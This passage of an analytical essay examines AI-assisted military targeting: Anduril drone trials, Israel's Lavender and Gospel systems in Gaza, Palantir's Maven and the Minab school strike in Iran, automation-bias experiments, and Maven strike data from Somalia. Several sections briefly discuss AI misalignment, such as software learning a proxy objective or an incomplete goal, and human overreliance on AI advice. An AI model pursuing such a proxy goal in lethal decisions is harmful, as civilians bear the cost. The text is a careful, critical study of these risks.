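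The failures on record from recent trials are much more mundane. *As Pentagon Races to Deploy AI, Operational Challenges Highlight Risks* (Spredemann, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, describes a May 2025 launch of 30 AI drone boats by the defence company Anduril and the US Navy. It says all 30 boats stalled in the water after their systems rejected their inputs, but it names no source for that number. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it also says that an August 2025 test of Anvil, Anduril's system for stopping enemy drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon after a mechanical fault.

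Anduril replied that these were "a small handful of alleged setbacks" at government testing and experimentation events, and that the entire point of testing is to find failures in controlled conditions. That is a fair defence of a test programme, as long as the company fixes the faults before anyone relies on the equipment in combat.

Neither case looks like misalignment. The boats stopped instead of pursuing a wrong goal, and the rejected inputs suggest a software malfunction or possibly a safety check that was too strict. Stopping is safer than acting on a misread order, though 30 boats adrift are a hazard to other ships. The fire was a hardware malfunction, and reports that call it an AI failure are misleading.

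Automatic targeting has faced a harder test in Ukraine, because jamming there often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Some drones carry software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software steers towards it by comparing successive camera images. Suppose the target is a tank. If the tank drives behind some trees and the software follows a bush instead, the software lacks skill, since its goal was still to follow the tank. If it follows an inflatable dummy, the enemy has deceived it. If it had learned to follow whatever gave the steadiest picture, it would be better described as misaligned. A crashed drone rarely leaves enough evidence to tell which of these failures occurred.

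Jamming also makes the choice between vetoes and approvals much harder. Spredemann quotes Jeff Stollman, a defence consultant, who says that autonomy could get drones past jamming but that designers must first anticipate every way it could go wrong. A drone that needs approval at the moment of firing can't fire once the enemy jams the link, while one that fires unless someone vetoes the strike has the same flaw as the drone in Hamilton's story. Having the pilot approve a particular target before the link fails is a sensible compromise, although nobody could then call the drone off if a civilian car pulled up beside the target ten seconds later.

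## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

A drone pilot in Ukraine picks the target before the software takes over. In Gaza, the Israeli military used software at a much earlier stage, when intelligence staff were deciding which people and buildings to propose for attack. The war there began after a Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people.

Much of what outsiders know about these tools comes from +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister news outlet, Local Call. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirm that they use two of the tools but reject much of what the outlets have reported about them.

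### People, buildings and homes

According to Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the two outlets, Lavender marked people suspected of belonging to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. The article, which the AI Incident Database reprints in *‘Lavender’* (2024), describes the method. Engineers fed the system data on known members. It learned what these people had in common, looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers then chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

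Nobody outside the military has a full list of the features Lavender uses. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, doesn't name Lavender but suggests some features for a system of this kind. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. The training data contains confirmed examples of what the designers want to find and a much larger group of people whom nobody has classified, but no confirmed civilians. Some of the unclassified people will be fighters, so the designers have to estimate how many, and they can't measure false alarms simply by counting the unclassified people who get high scores.

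The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommended buildings and other places as targets. Intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* said that its automatic recommendations included attacks on the private homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that an AI-based targeting unit had produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas in earlier years the military had sometimes produced 50 a year for Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was comparing how fast staff could propose targets, not how many they attacked.

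The "Where's Daddy?" system alerted officers when a listed person had entered the family home. The officers who spoke to Abraham said the army preferred to strike suspects there, usually at night, because they were easier to find at home. This preference endangered families before anyone had estimated how many of them a bomb would kill.

A phone's location can also differ from its owner's. In *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), one soldier describes a case in which the military bombed a man's apartment after he had gone out and left his phone behind. His two young daughters were at home, and both died.

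### The officers' account and the military's

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these systems. Four said Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 people. Before the war, the army had reserved strikes on family homes for senior commanders, and officers built a lengthy case against each one. After 7 October, the army decided to allow such strikes on every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever their rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used Lavender to find them.

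About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists wholesale. One senior officer said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

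Two of the officers said that in the early weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member, when it had previously allowed none, and that on several occasions it allowed more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander.

The IDF (2024) give a very different account in a public explanation. They describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and say it is not a list of people whom the military may attack. They say the Gospel suggests places that an analyst might look into. Under the military's procedures, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm. The IDF last updated the explanation on 19 October 2026 and still say that both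 tools only assist analysts. The explanation does not mention "Where's Daddy?".

Some lawyers find the military's version plausible. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the use of these tools a "very preliminary" part of the process.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most of the IDF's explanation concerns what the regulations require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. A rule requiring an independent examination does not show that anyone spent more than 20 seconds on one. But an intelligence officer who approves a name may never see what happens to the file afterwards, including a later decision not to strike.

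The description of Lavender as a mere database is less convincing. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. The commander described a system that rates people by their resemblance to known militants and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that humans make the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that the military had a system that scored people, but it doesn't establish how officers used Lavender in the war.

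In September 2026, the documentary *NAZA*, which Abraham made with Rachel Szor, presented testimony from 24 anonymous military insiders. Its title is short for the Hebrew term for collateral damage. The IDF said that nobody could verify who the speakers were or whether they had served, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. The same newspaper's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* makes the reasonable objection that the 24 speak about different subjects, so they don't all corroborate one another. The film also draws on Abraham's earlier reporting and shares some of its claims, so it is only partly independent evidence for them. The film-makers reply that they checked testimony against classified documents and spoke to more than 100 people familiar with the systems.

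### What a 90 per cent score hides

If the sample was right and one flagged person in ten had no link to Hamas, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 of them. The officers say the army knew this and accepted it. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* notes that no independent body has audited the figure.

Chance alone could not have distorted the measured error rate very much. If the checkers looked at 300 names, for instance, the true rate would probably lie between about 7 and 13 per cent. The larger limitation is that they were checking people whom Lavender had already flagged. This kind of check can estimate how many names on the list are wrong, but not how many fighters the system missed or how often it would flag an ordinary resident.

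People often confuse these rates, but they can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system scores 500,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters, or 27,000 people, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 470,000, or 9,400 people. The system therefore flags 36,400 people, and about 26 per cent of them are not fighters.

The error is so large because non-fighters outnumber fighters by almost 16 to one. Statisticians call the share of fighters in the population the base rate. If the system scored 2.3 million people with the same 30,000 fighters among them, and was just as good at telling fighters from other people, it would wrongly flag 45,400 people, and 63 per cent of the names on its list would belong to non-fighters.

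Raising the threshold makes the list shorter, with a smaller share of non-fighters, but misses more fighters. Lowering it does the reverse. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the rates in all three rows are invented.

| Threshold | Fighters caught | Others wrongly flagged | People flagged | Share who are not fighters | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21,000 (70%) | 2,350 (0.5%) | 23,350 | 10% | 9,000 |
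| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,400 (2%) | 36,400 | 26% | 3,000 |
| Low | 29,100 (97%) | 28,200 (6%) | 57,300 | 49% | 900 |

Lowering the threshold adds people who are much less likely to be fighters than the list's average suggests. Going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 20,900 people, of whom 18,800, or 90 per cent, are not fighters, because the most likely fighters were already on the list.

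A senior officer told Abraham that on days when they ran out of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors were shouting at them for more. If this is true, the 90 per cent result from the original sample would not apply to the extra names. The army would have needed a new sample at each new threshold, ideally drawn only from the people added by the change.

A careful human check could remove many of the errors, but it takes more time as the list grows. Twenty seconds for each of the 36,400 names in the example comes to about 200 hours of work, which 20 officers could finish in a long day. At an hour per name, the same officers would need about 76 days, working around the clock. A check that only confirms that the target is a man can't catch men the system flagged by mistake.

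### The label

A system of this kind depends on three human decisions: what counts as a fighter in the training data, where to set the threshold, and how many civilian deaths to allow in a strike. Public debate tends to conflate them, although they fail in different ways.

The training label determines what the model detects. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who do rescue work. A model trained on this data would flag other civilians who communicate like rescue workers. The officers also described errors involving police, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

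The label also affects the reported accuracy. The checkers asked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. If they used as loose a definition as the training team, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The share of people on the list who did not fight would then have been higher than 10 per cent.

This comes closest to misalignment of anything in the officers' account. If commanders wanted to find fighters and the model had learned to find people connected with the Hamas government, a more capable model would only have found more rescue workers. By CNAS's proposed test, that points to a wrong objective rather than a lack of skill. The fault could equally be described as bad training data, since correcting the labels would fix it.

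However, at least some of this was deliberate. The senior officer said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the system then began listing police officers and civil defence staff. He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them. The list apparently matched what the people who set the definition had asked for, even if the officers who received it did not want it.

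War could also have broken the link between the features and what they were supposed to detect, as Langosco and colleagues did deliberately by moving the coin. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* summarises an analysis by Human Rights Watch (2024) of the Israeli military's publications, which described methods that treat repeated changes of phone or address as signs of membership. In peacetime, such changes might help to identify militants. But +972 Magazine reports that the UN counted 1.7 million people displaced within Gaza by late November 2023, about three-quarters of the population. Almost anyone might then have moved several times and borrowed a relative's phone. Human Rights Watch could not establish exactly what data Lavender uses, so nobody can say whether this happened.

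### Permitted civilian deaths

Commanders themselves set the number of civilians they were willing to kill, so no change to Lavender would have altered it. A perfectly aligned system would have carried out their policy.

Another invented example shows how much this number matters. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 homes, each to kill one junior fighter, and allows up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. If the system has identified one target in ten wrongly, the policy permits up to 20,100 civilian deaths, counting 20 in each home plus the 100 men who were not fighters. If a perfect system removed those men from the list, the army would strike 900 homes and the ceiling would fall by about a tenth, to 18,000. If the army instead kept the flawed system and cut the limit from 20 to five, the ceiling would fall by about three-quarters, to 5,100. These are upper limits, and real strikes might kill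 far fewer people.

Evidence for a limit of 20 comes from a separate investigation as well as from Abraham's sources. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* cites this investigation, which used dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation found an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, while fighting was still going on in southern Israel. The order let mid-ranking officers authorise strikes on a much wider range of targets, including low-ranking fighters, at the risk of killing up to 20 civilians.

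The IDF acknowledge that commanders used numerical thresholds for expected civilian harm. They say that strikes with higher estimates needed a more senior officer's approval, and that the approving officer had to judge in each case whether the harm would be excessive. +972 Magazine's sources gave a different account in 2023. One said that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could strike every target in their files with an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths. By this account, a low enough estimate more or less replaced the case-by-case judgment the IDF describe.

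*NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece in the Jewish Chronicle, defends the practice of estimating deaths. It points out that Western armies make the same kind of estimate and that the law of war requires them to assess foreseeable civilian harm. An estimate can lead officers to choose a smaller bomb, send a warning or cancel the strike, and an army that made no estimates would be worse. But how much an estimate restrains an attack depends on the limit set for civilian deaths, and officers can follow the same procedure whether that limit is zero or 20.

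The figure of 20 is much better supported than the claim by one speaker in *NAZA* that commanders had approved the risk of killing 500 civilians for a single target. The IDF deny ever planning, approving or carrying out a strike with an expected toll anywhere near that. The film offers no evidence for the claim beyond the one interview, according to the Times of Israel, and it doesn't show that such a strike took place.

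The estimates could also be wrong. Abraham reports that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household, and that bombs sometimes hit a home after the target had left, because officers had not checked in real time that the target was still there. An officer who meant to stay within the limit could therefore have exceeded it, or killed a family without hitting the target.

### Orders and speed

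Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the systems gave Israel's leaders what they wanted. According to an account later published by an Israeli newspaper, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When he heard that the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets". On 9 October the military's spokesman said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy".

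Ben Daniel calls the war a genocide, which Israel denies, but his point about the software doesn't depend on that word, and the dates support it. Commanders loosened the policy on the first day of the war, with an order that accepted up to 20 civilian deaths. The army didn't approve the wholesale use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks later.

Mistaken identity also explains little of the first days of bombing. The military said it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, and it classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", such as tower blocks and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such targets told +972 Magazine that the purpose was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said every one of these attacks had a legitimate military target.

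Other evidence supports the view that volume and speed displaced judgement. One member of the targeting unit told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A count of targets is a proxy, and staff who must keep it rising have a strong incentive to lower thresholds and shorten checks. The proxy influenced people as much as software, much as target dates led Air Force repair depots to change their records.

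Faster target generation also removed a practical limit on bombing. The military said that it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with between 103 and 122 a day in the 51-day war of 2014. Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets of military value within weeks, because staff could not find new ones fast enough. This shortage slowed the bombing, although no rule required it. Once software could propose targets faster than aircraft could strike them, the only limits left were the ones that commanders had chosen and had just relaxed.

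Some officers preferred the machine, including the senior officer who described the 20-second checks. He said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said, and "that made it easier". He may be right that grieving officers would have made more mistakes, but testing this would require an error rate for officers working without Lavender, which the military does not appear to have published. The army also seems to have had only a rough idea of whom its strikes had killed. In late November 2023, it estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 of the almost 15,000 dead were militants.

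By the officers' account, human decisions explain most of the harm. The army chose to bomb junior members at home, allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each, and accepted a known error rate. Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" made this possible on a large scale, and the loose training label probably made it worse. The protocol the officers described required only the 20-second check, so the check's brevity was not automation bias in the usual sense.

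The IDF says commanders wanted an independent examination of every target. If that is true and the officers' testimony is also accurate, then the demand for more targets led staff to break the commanders' own rules, and the 20-second check would have been a failure of supervision that commanders should have noticed. The officers say commanders knew, since the army approved the use of the lists after seeing the results of the sample.

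## Maven and the Minab school strike

The Israeli army used software to find new people to attack. In the American and Israeli war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US planners instead used the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir, to help them work through a very long list of places. The list included a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Officials, journalists and Palantir disagree about how much Maven contributed to the strike on the school.

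### From drone video to an approved strike

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to train computer vision software to recognise objects in drone video. Google was the project's first technology partner, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars. Google left in 2018 after protests about its part in AI targeting, and Palantir took its place.

The Maven Smart System puts information from radar, satellites, drones and electronic communications on one map, which the military calls a common operating picture. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit a target and generates attack plans, including direction and munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these functions at a Palantir conference in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

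Suppose a drone films a mobile radar beside a road. Image-recognition software marks the vehicle as a possible target, and the mark appears on the map next to anything other sensors have detected there. An analyst decides whether the vehicle is a radar. If it is, Maven can suggest an aircraft, a weapon and the amount of fuel for the attack. Lawyers and other staff review the proposal, and a commander decides whether to strike. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that officers can plan strikes by clicking and dragging within one program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

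Maven is worse than human analysts at recognising objects. It correctly identified about 60 per cent of them, against 84 per cent for the analysts, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so newer models may do better. Armies want the software anyway because it can examine far more images. If analysts have time for only 1,000 of 10,000 images, each showing one object, they will identify about 840 objects. The software could go through all 10,000 and identify 6,000, but it would miss or mislabel the other 4,000, and the analysts wouldn't have time to find out which.

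Even a correct detection gives a commander little information about who is inside a vehicle. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports the account of a survivor named Barakat, who said he was on his way home from work at an olive press with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but the commander had too little information about the people in it.

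Language models came later. Albergotti describes Anthropic's Claude as a tool that scans and summarises documents for Maven, and says such models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a public dispute at the time. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role, saying Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Both descriptions could be true if Claude mostly summarised and ranked places that were already on a list, but no public account settles whether it did.

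### The strike of 28 February

US officials said the air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. The provincial governor said the Shajareh Tayyebeh school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, Hindustan Times reports, citing a Bloomberg investigation. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds.

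Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave the highest figure, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168, and the UN human rights chief referred to "a reported 168" in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026). Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives two lower counts. Minab's prosecutor reported 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, although the categories he listed add up to 155. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

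WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says that Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, also gives a toll of 156 dead, including 120 children. These numbers match the prosecutor's exactly, so they may not be a separate count. The two most detailed tallies differ by one death in total and three among the children, so the higher early figures were probably overcounts.

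President Donald Trump at one point said, without evidence, that Iran had struck the school. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry pointed to American responsibility and outdated data. Shalev reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

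A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says the mission ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The deaths therefore resulted from the planners' mistaken beliefs about the building, not from a guidance malfunction.

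### An entry nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard navy base, and US intelligence still listed it as a military facility. But satellite images showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings appearing at the site over almost a decade, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had also been online for years.

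An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but they used seven-year-old imagery and nobody updated the database.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency is supposed to replace it with a more automated one, MARS, but is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors at GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Finishing MARS on time would not necessarily have saved the school, because without a link to the analyst's tool, MARS would have held the same old entry.

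The US military also has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting.

Albergotti describes a further review, in which people check each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. That comparison could well have shown the new walls, but reviewers request it only when they are already suspicious, and someone looking at a single old image would have seen no reason to be.

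Centcom also had a team whose job was to reduce civilian harm. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and that nobody on it looked at the Minab site before the strike. After talks with Iran collapsed, planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If the team had three days and worked ten hours a day, ten people could have spent 18 minutes on each of 1,000 sites, while one person would have had less than two. In 18 minutes, someone could have searched the web for a school at the address, though not studied the site thoroughly.

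### Human analysts or Maven

Albergotti's article appeared in Semafor on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike, when many critics were blaming AI. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs to build target lists. The Guard compound would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose well in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. A week earlier, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had also reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause.

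The article also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can take in more information than people can and even an internet search might have revealed the school. This argument is less convincing, because US forces were already using Maven, with Claude inside it, and no published account mentions a warning from either. The ability to search for the school would not have helped unless someone had set up the software to do so.

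Bloomberg's investigation followed in September and drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal inquiry. According to Hindustan Times, these officials said that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed faulty intelligence, old images, staff cuts, and the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) adds that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school.

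Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack, the company built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, according to Semafor's sources, while others trusted Maven to catch such errors, according to Bloomberg's. Palantir's denial is also consistent with this, because a program not designed to find stale intelligence would not have found any. Where the accounts differ, Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence because they took part in the inquiry. But they remain anonymous, and outsiders can't check how many people relied on Maven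 in this way or whether any of them handled the Minab file. It is also unclear what Centcom or Palantir had told users to expect.

The proposed target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in its military status remained high throughout. If five reviewers worked independently and each had an 80 per cent chance of spotting a misclassified building, all five would miss the error only about once in 3,000 cases. If they took the building's status from the same database entry, they would all make the same mistake, and adding reviewers who did the same would not help. Showing the entry on a shared screen can make this worse, because people may mistake their colleagues' agreement for independent confirmation. The Patriot crews made a similar error in 2003 when two batteries reported the same false missile.

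On 17 September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the US had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

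According to the mission's report, the US also relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it. This doesn't fit easily with the other accounts. If so, planners may have had a recent reason to strike that building, and the old entry was only part of the error. The Pentagon's own report might settle this, but the department has been slow to release it. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the department had delayed a related intelligence review.

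In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that the report on the school strike would be withheld until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that both houses of Congress had drafted clauses to force the report's release. A Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing.

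### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Automation bias is hard to prove from a single strike because nobody can rerun the decision without the software, but experiments can come close to that comparison. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and descriptions of the adviser's competence varied. Horowitz and Kahn examined whether participants changed their answers to match the advice.

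People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected people's choices. This suggests that a short introductory course could make an officer trust a system like Maven more than no course at all. But the participants were members of the public, and professional targeting staff have different training and face far greater consequences.

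Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Across two experiments, 558 participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The task was designed to leave people unsure of their memory, which probably made them easier to sway.

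These experiments test whether people follow wrong advice. Bloomberg's sources describe a different mistake, in which staff apparently took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. Pilots and plant operators make the same kind of error when they stop watching their instruments because an alarm has always sounded before. The laboratory results make overreliance at Centcom more believable, but they can't show how common it was or whether it changed the decision about the school.

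Palantir's new checks could reduce bad strikes and still encourage reviewers to look less closely. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Centcom has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Suppose ten of 1,000 listed sites are no longer military, and a checking program flags nine of those ten, along with 10 per cent of the 990 valid ones. Staff would have 108 flagged sites to examine, including nine that are no longer military. The other 892 would include one more. That is a large improvement, but a reviewer who had seen hundreds of unflagged sites turn out to be valid would have little reason to examine the remaining invalid one closely.

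### Bad data and missing checks

Bad data best explains how the school became a target. Experts told Albergotti that the military would have removed any target it knew to be a school, so it would probably have taken the building off its list if someone had copied the 2019 note into the official database. Changing Maven's objective would not have corrected the entry. The F-35's logistics system similarly grounded airworthy aircraft because their electronic records were wrong.

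The strike shows little sign of misalignment. As far as anyone has shown, Maven treated the building as a military site because the record listed it as one. By CNAS's test this was a reliability problem, since a more capable version that also read public websites might have caught the error. The best argument for misalignment is that target-ranking software may weigh military value and speed but not the age of the evidence, which would be an incomplete objective of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. This remains a guess because neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how Maven ranks targets.

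Automation bias probably contributed to the failure to stop the strike, but it doesn't explain the original error. Human decisions about speed and staffing matter at least as much. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

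Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI targeting systems also amplify existing failures, so it is too narrow to ask only whether one mistook the school for a military target. If one database entry in 200 is dangerously out of date, a force that can strike 50 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every four days, which leaves time to investigate between errors. A force that strikes 1,000 on the first day should expect to hit five wrong targets before anyone has investigated the first. Software that makes the larger attack possible can therefore increase the number of wrong strikes without adding any errors of its own.

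### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether targeting software makes misidentification more or less common overall. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Albergotti makes a similar argument by analogy with self-driving cars, saying they still cause some terrible accidents but far fewer than human drivers do. Shabibi's study, which Airwars and The Intercept published on 18 November 2026, tests the claim against strike records from Somalia, one of the first places where the US used Maven.

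US forces had been fighting insurgents in Somalia, mainly Al Shabaab, for more than a decade. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book Shabibi draws on, they introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

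The study compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it, using Airwars' records of strikes that local and other sources attribute to US forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results, and the third row is calculated from them by simple division.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
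| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The difference between the two periods in the share of strikes with reported harm could easily be chance, because one in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine.

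Policy changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, according to The Intercept (2020). This removed a rule that allowed strikes only with near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even if software played no part.

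The timing suggests that policy mattered a lot. The US carried out at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than three times the previous year's total, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The looser rules also covered about nine months of the study's "before" period, which further weakens the comparison. Comparing those nine months with the months just after Maven arrived would be fairer, although there would be few strikes to compare.

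The death counts vary widely by source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists between 91 and 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from reports that it grades as fair or that US forces have confirmed. US forces have confirmed five deaths. The study's two minimum figures total 104 for just four years, above Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign, so the study probably includes some reports that Airwars grades as weaker.

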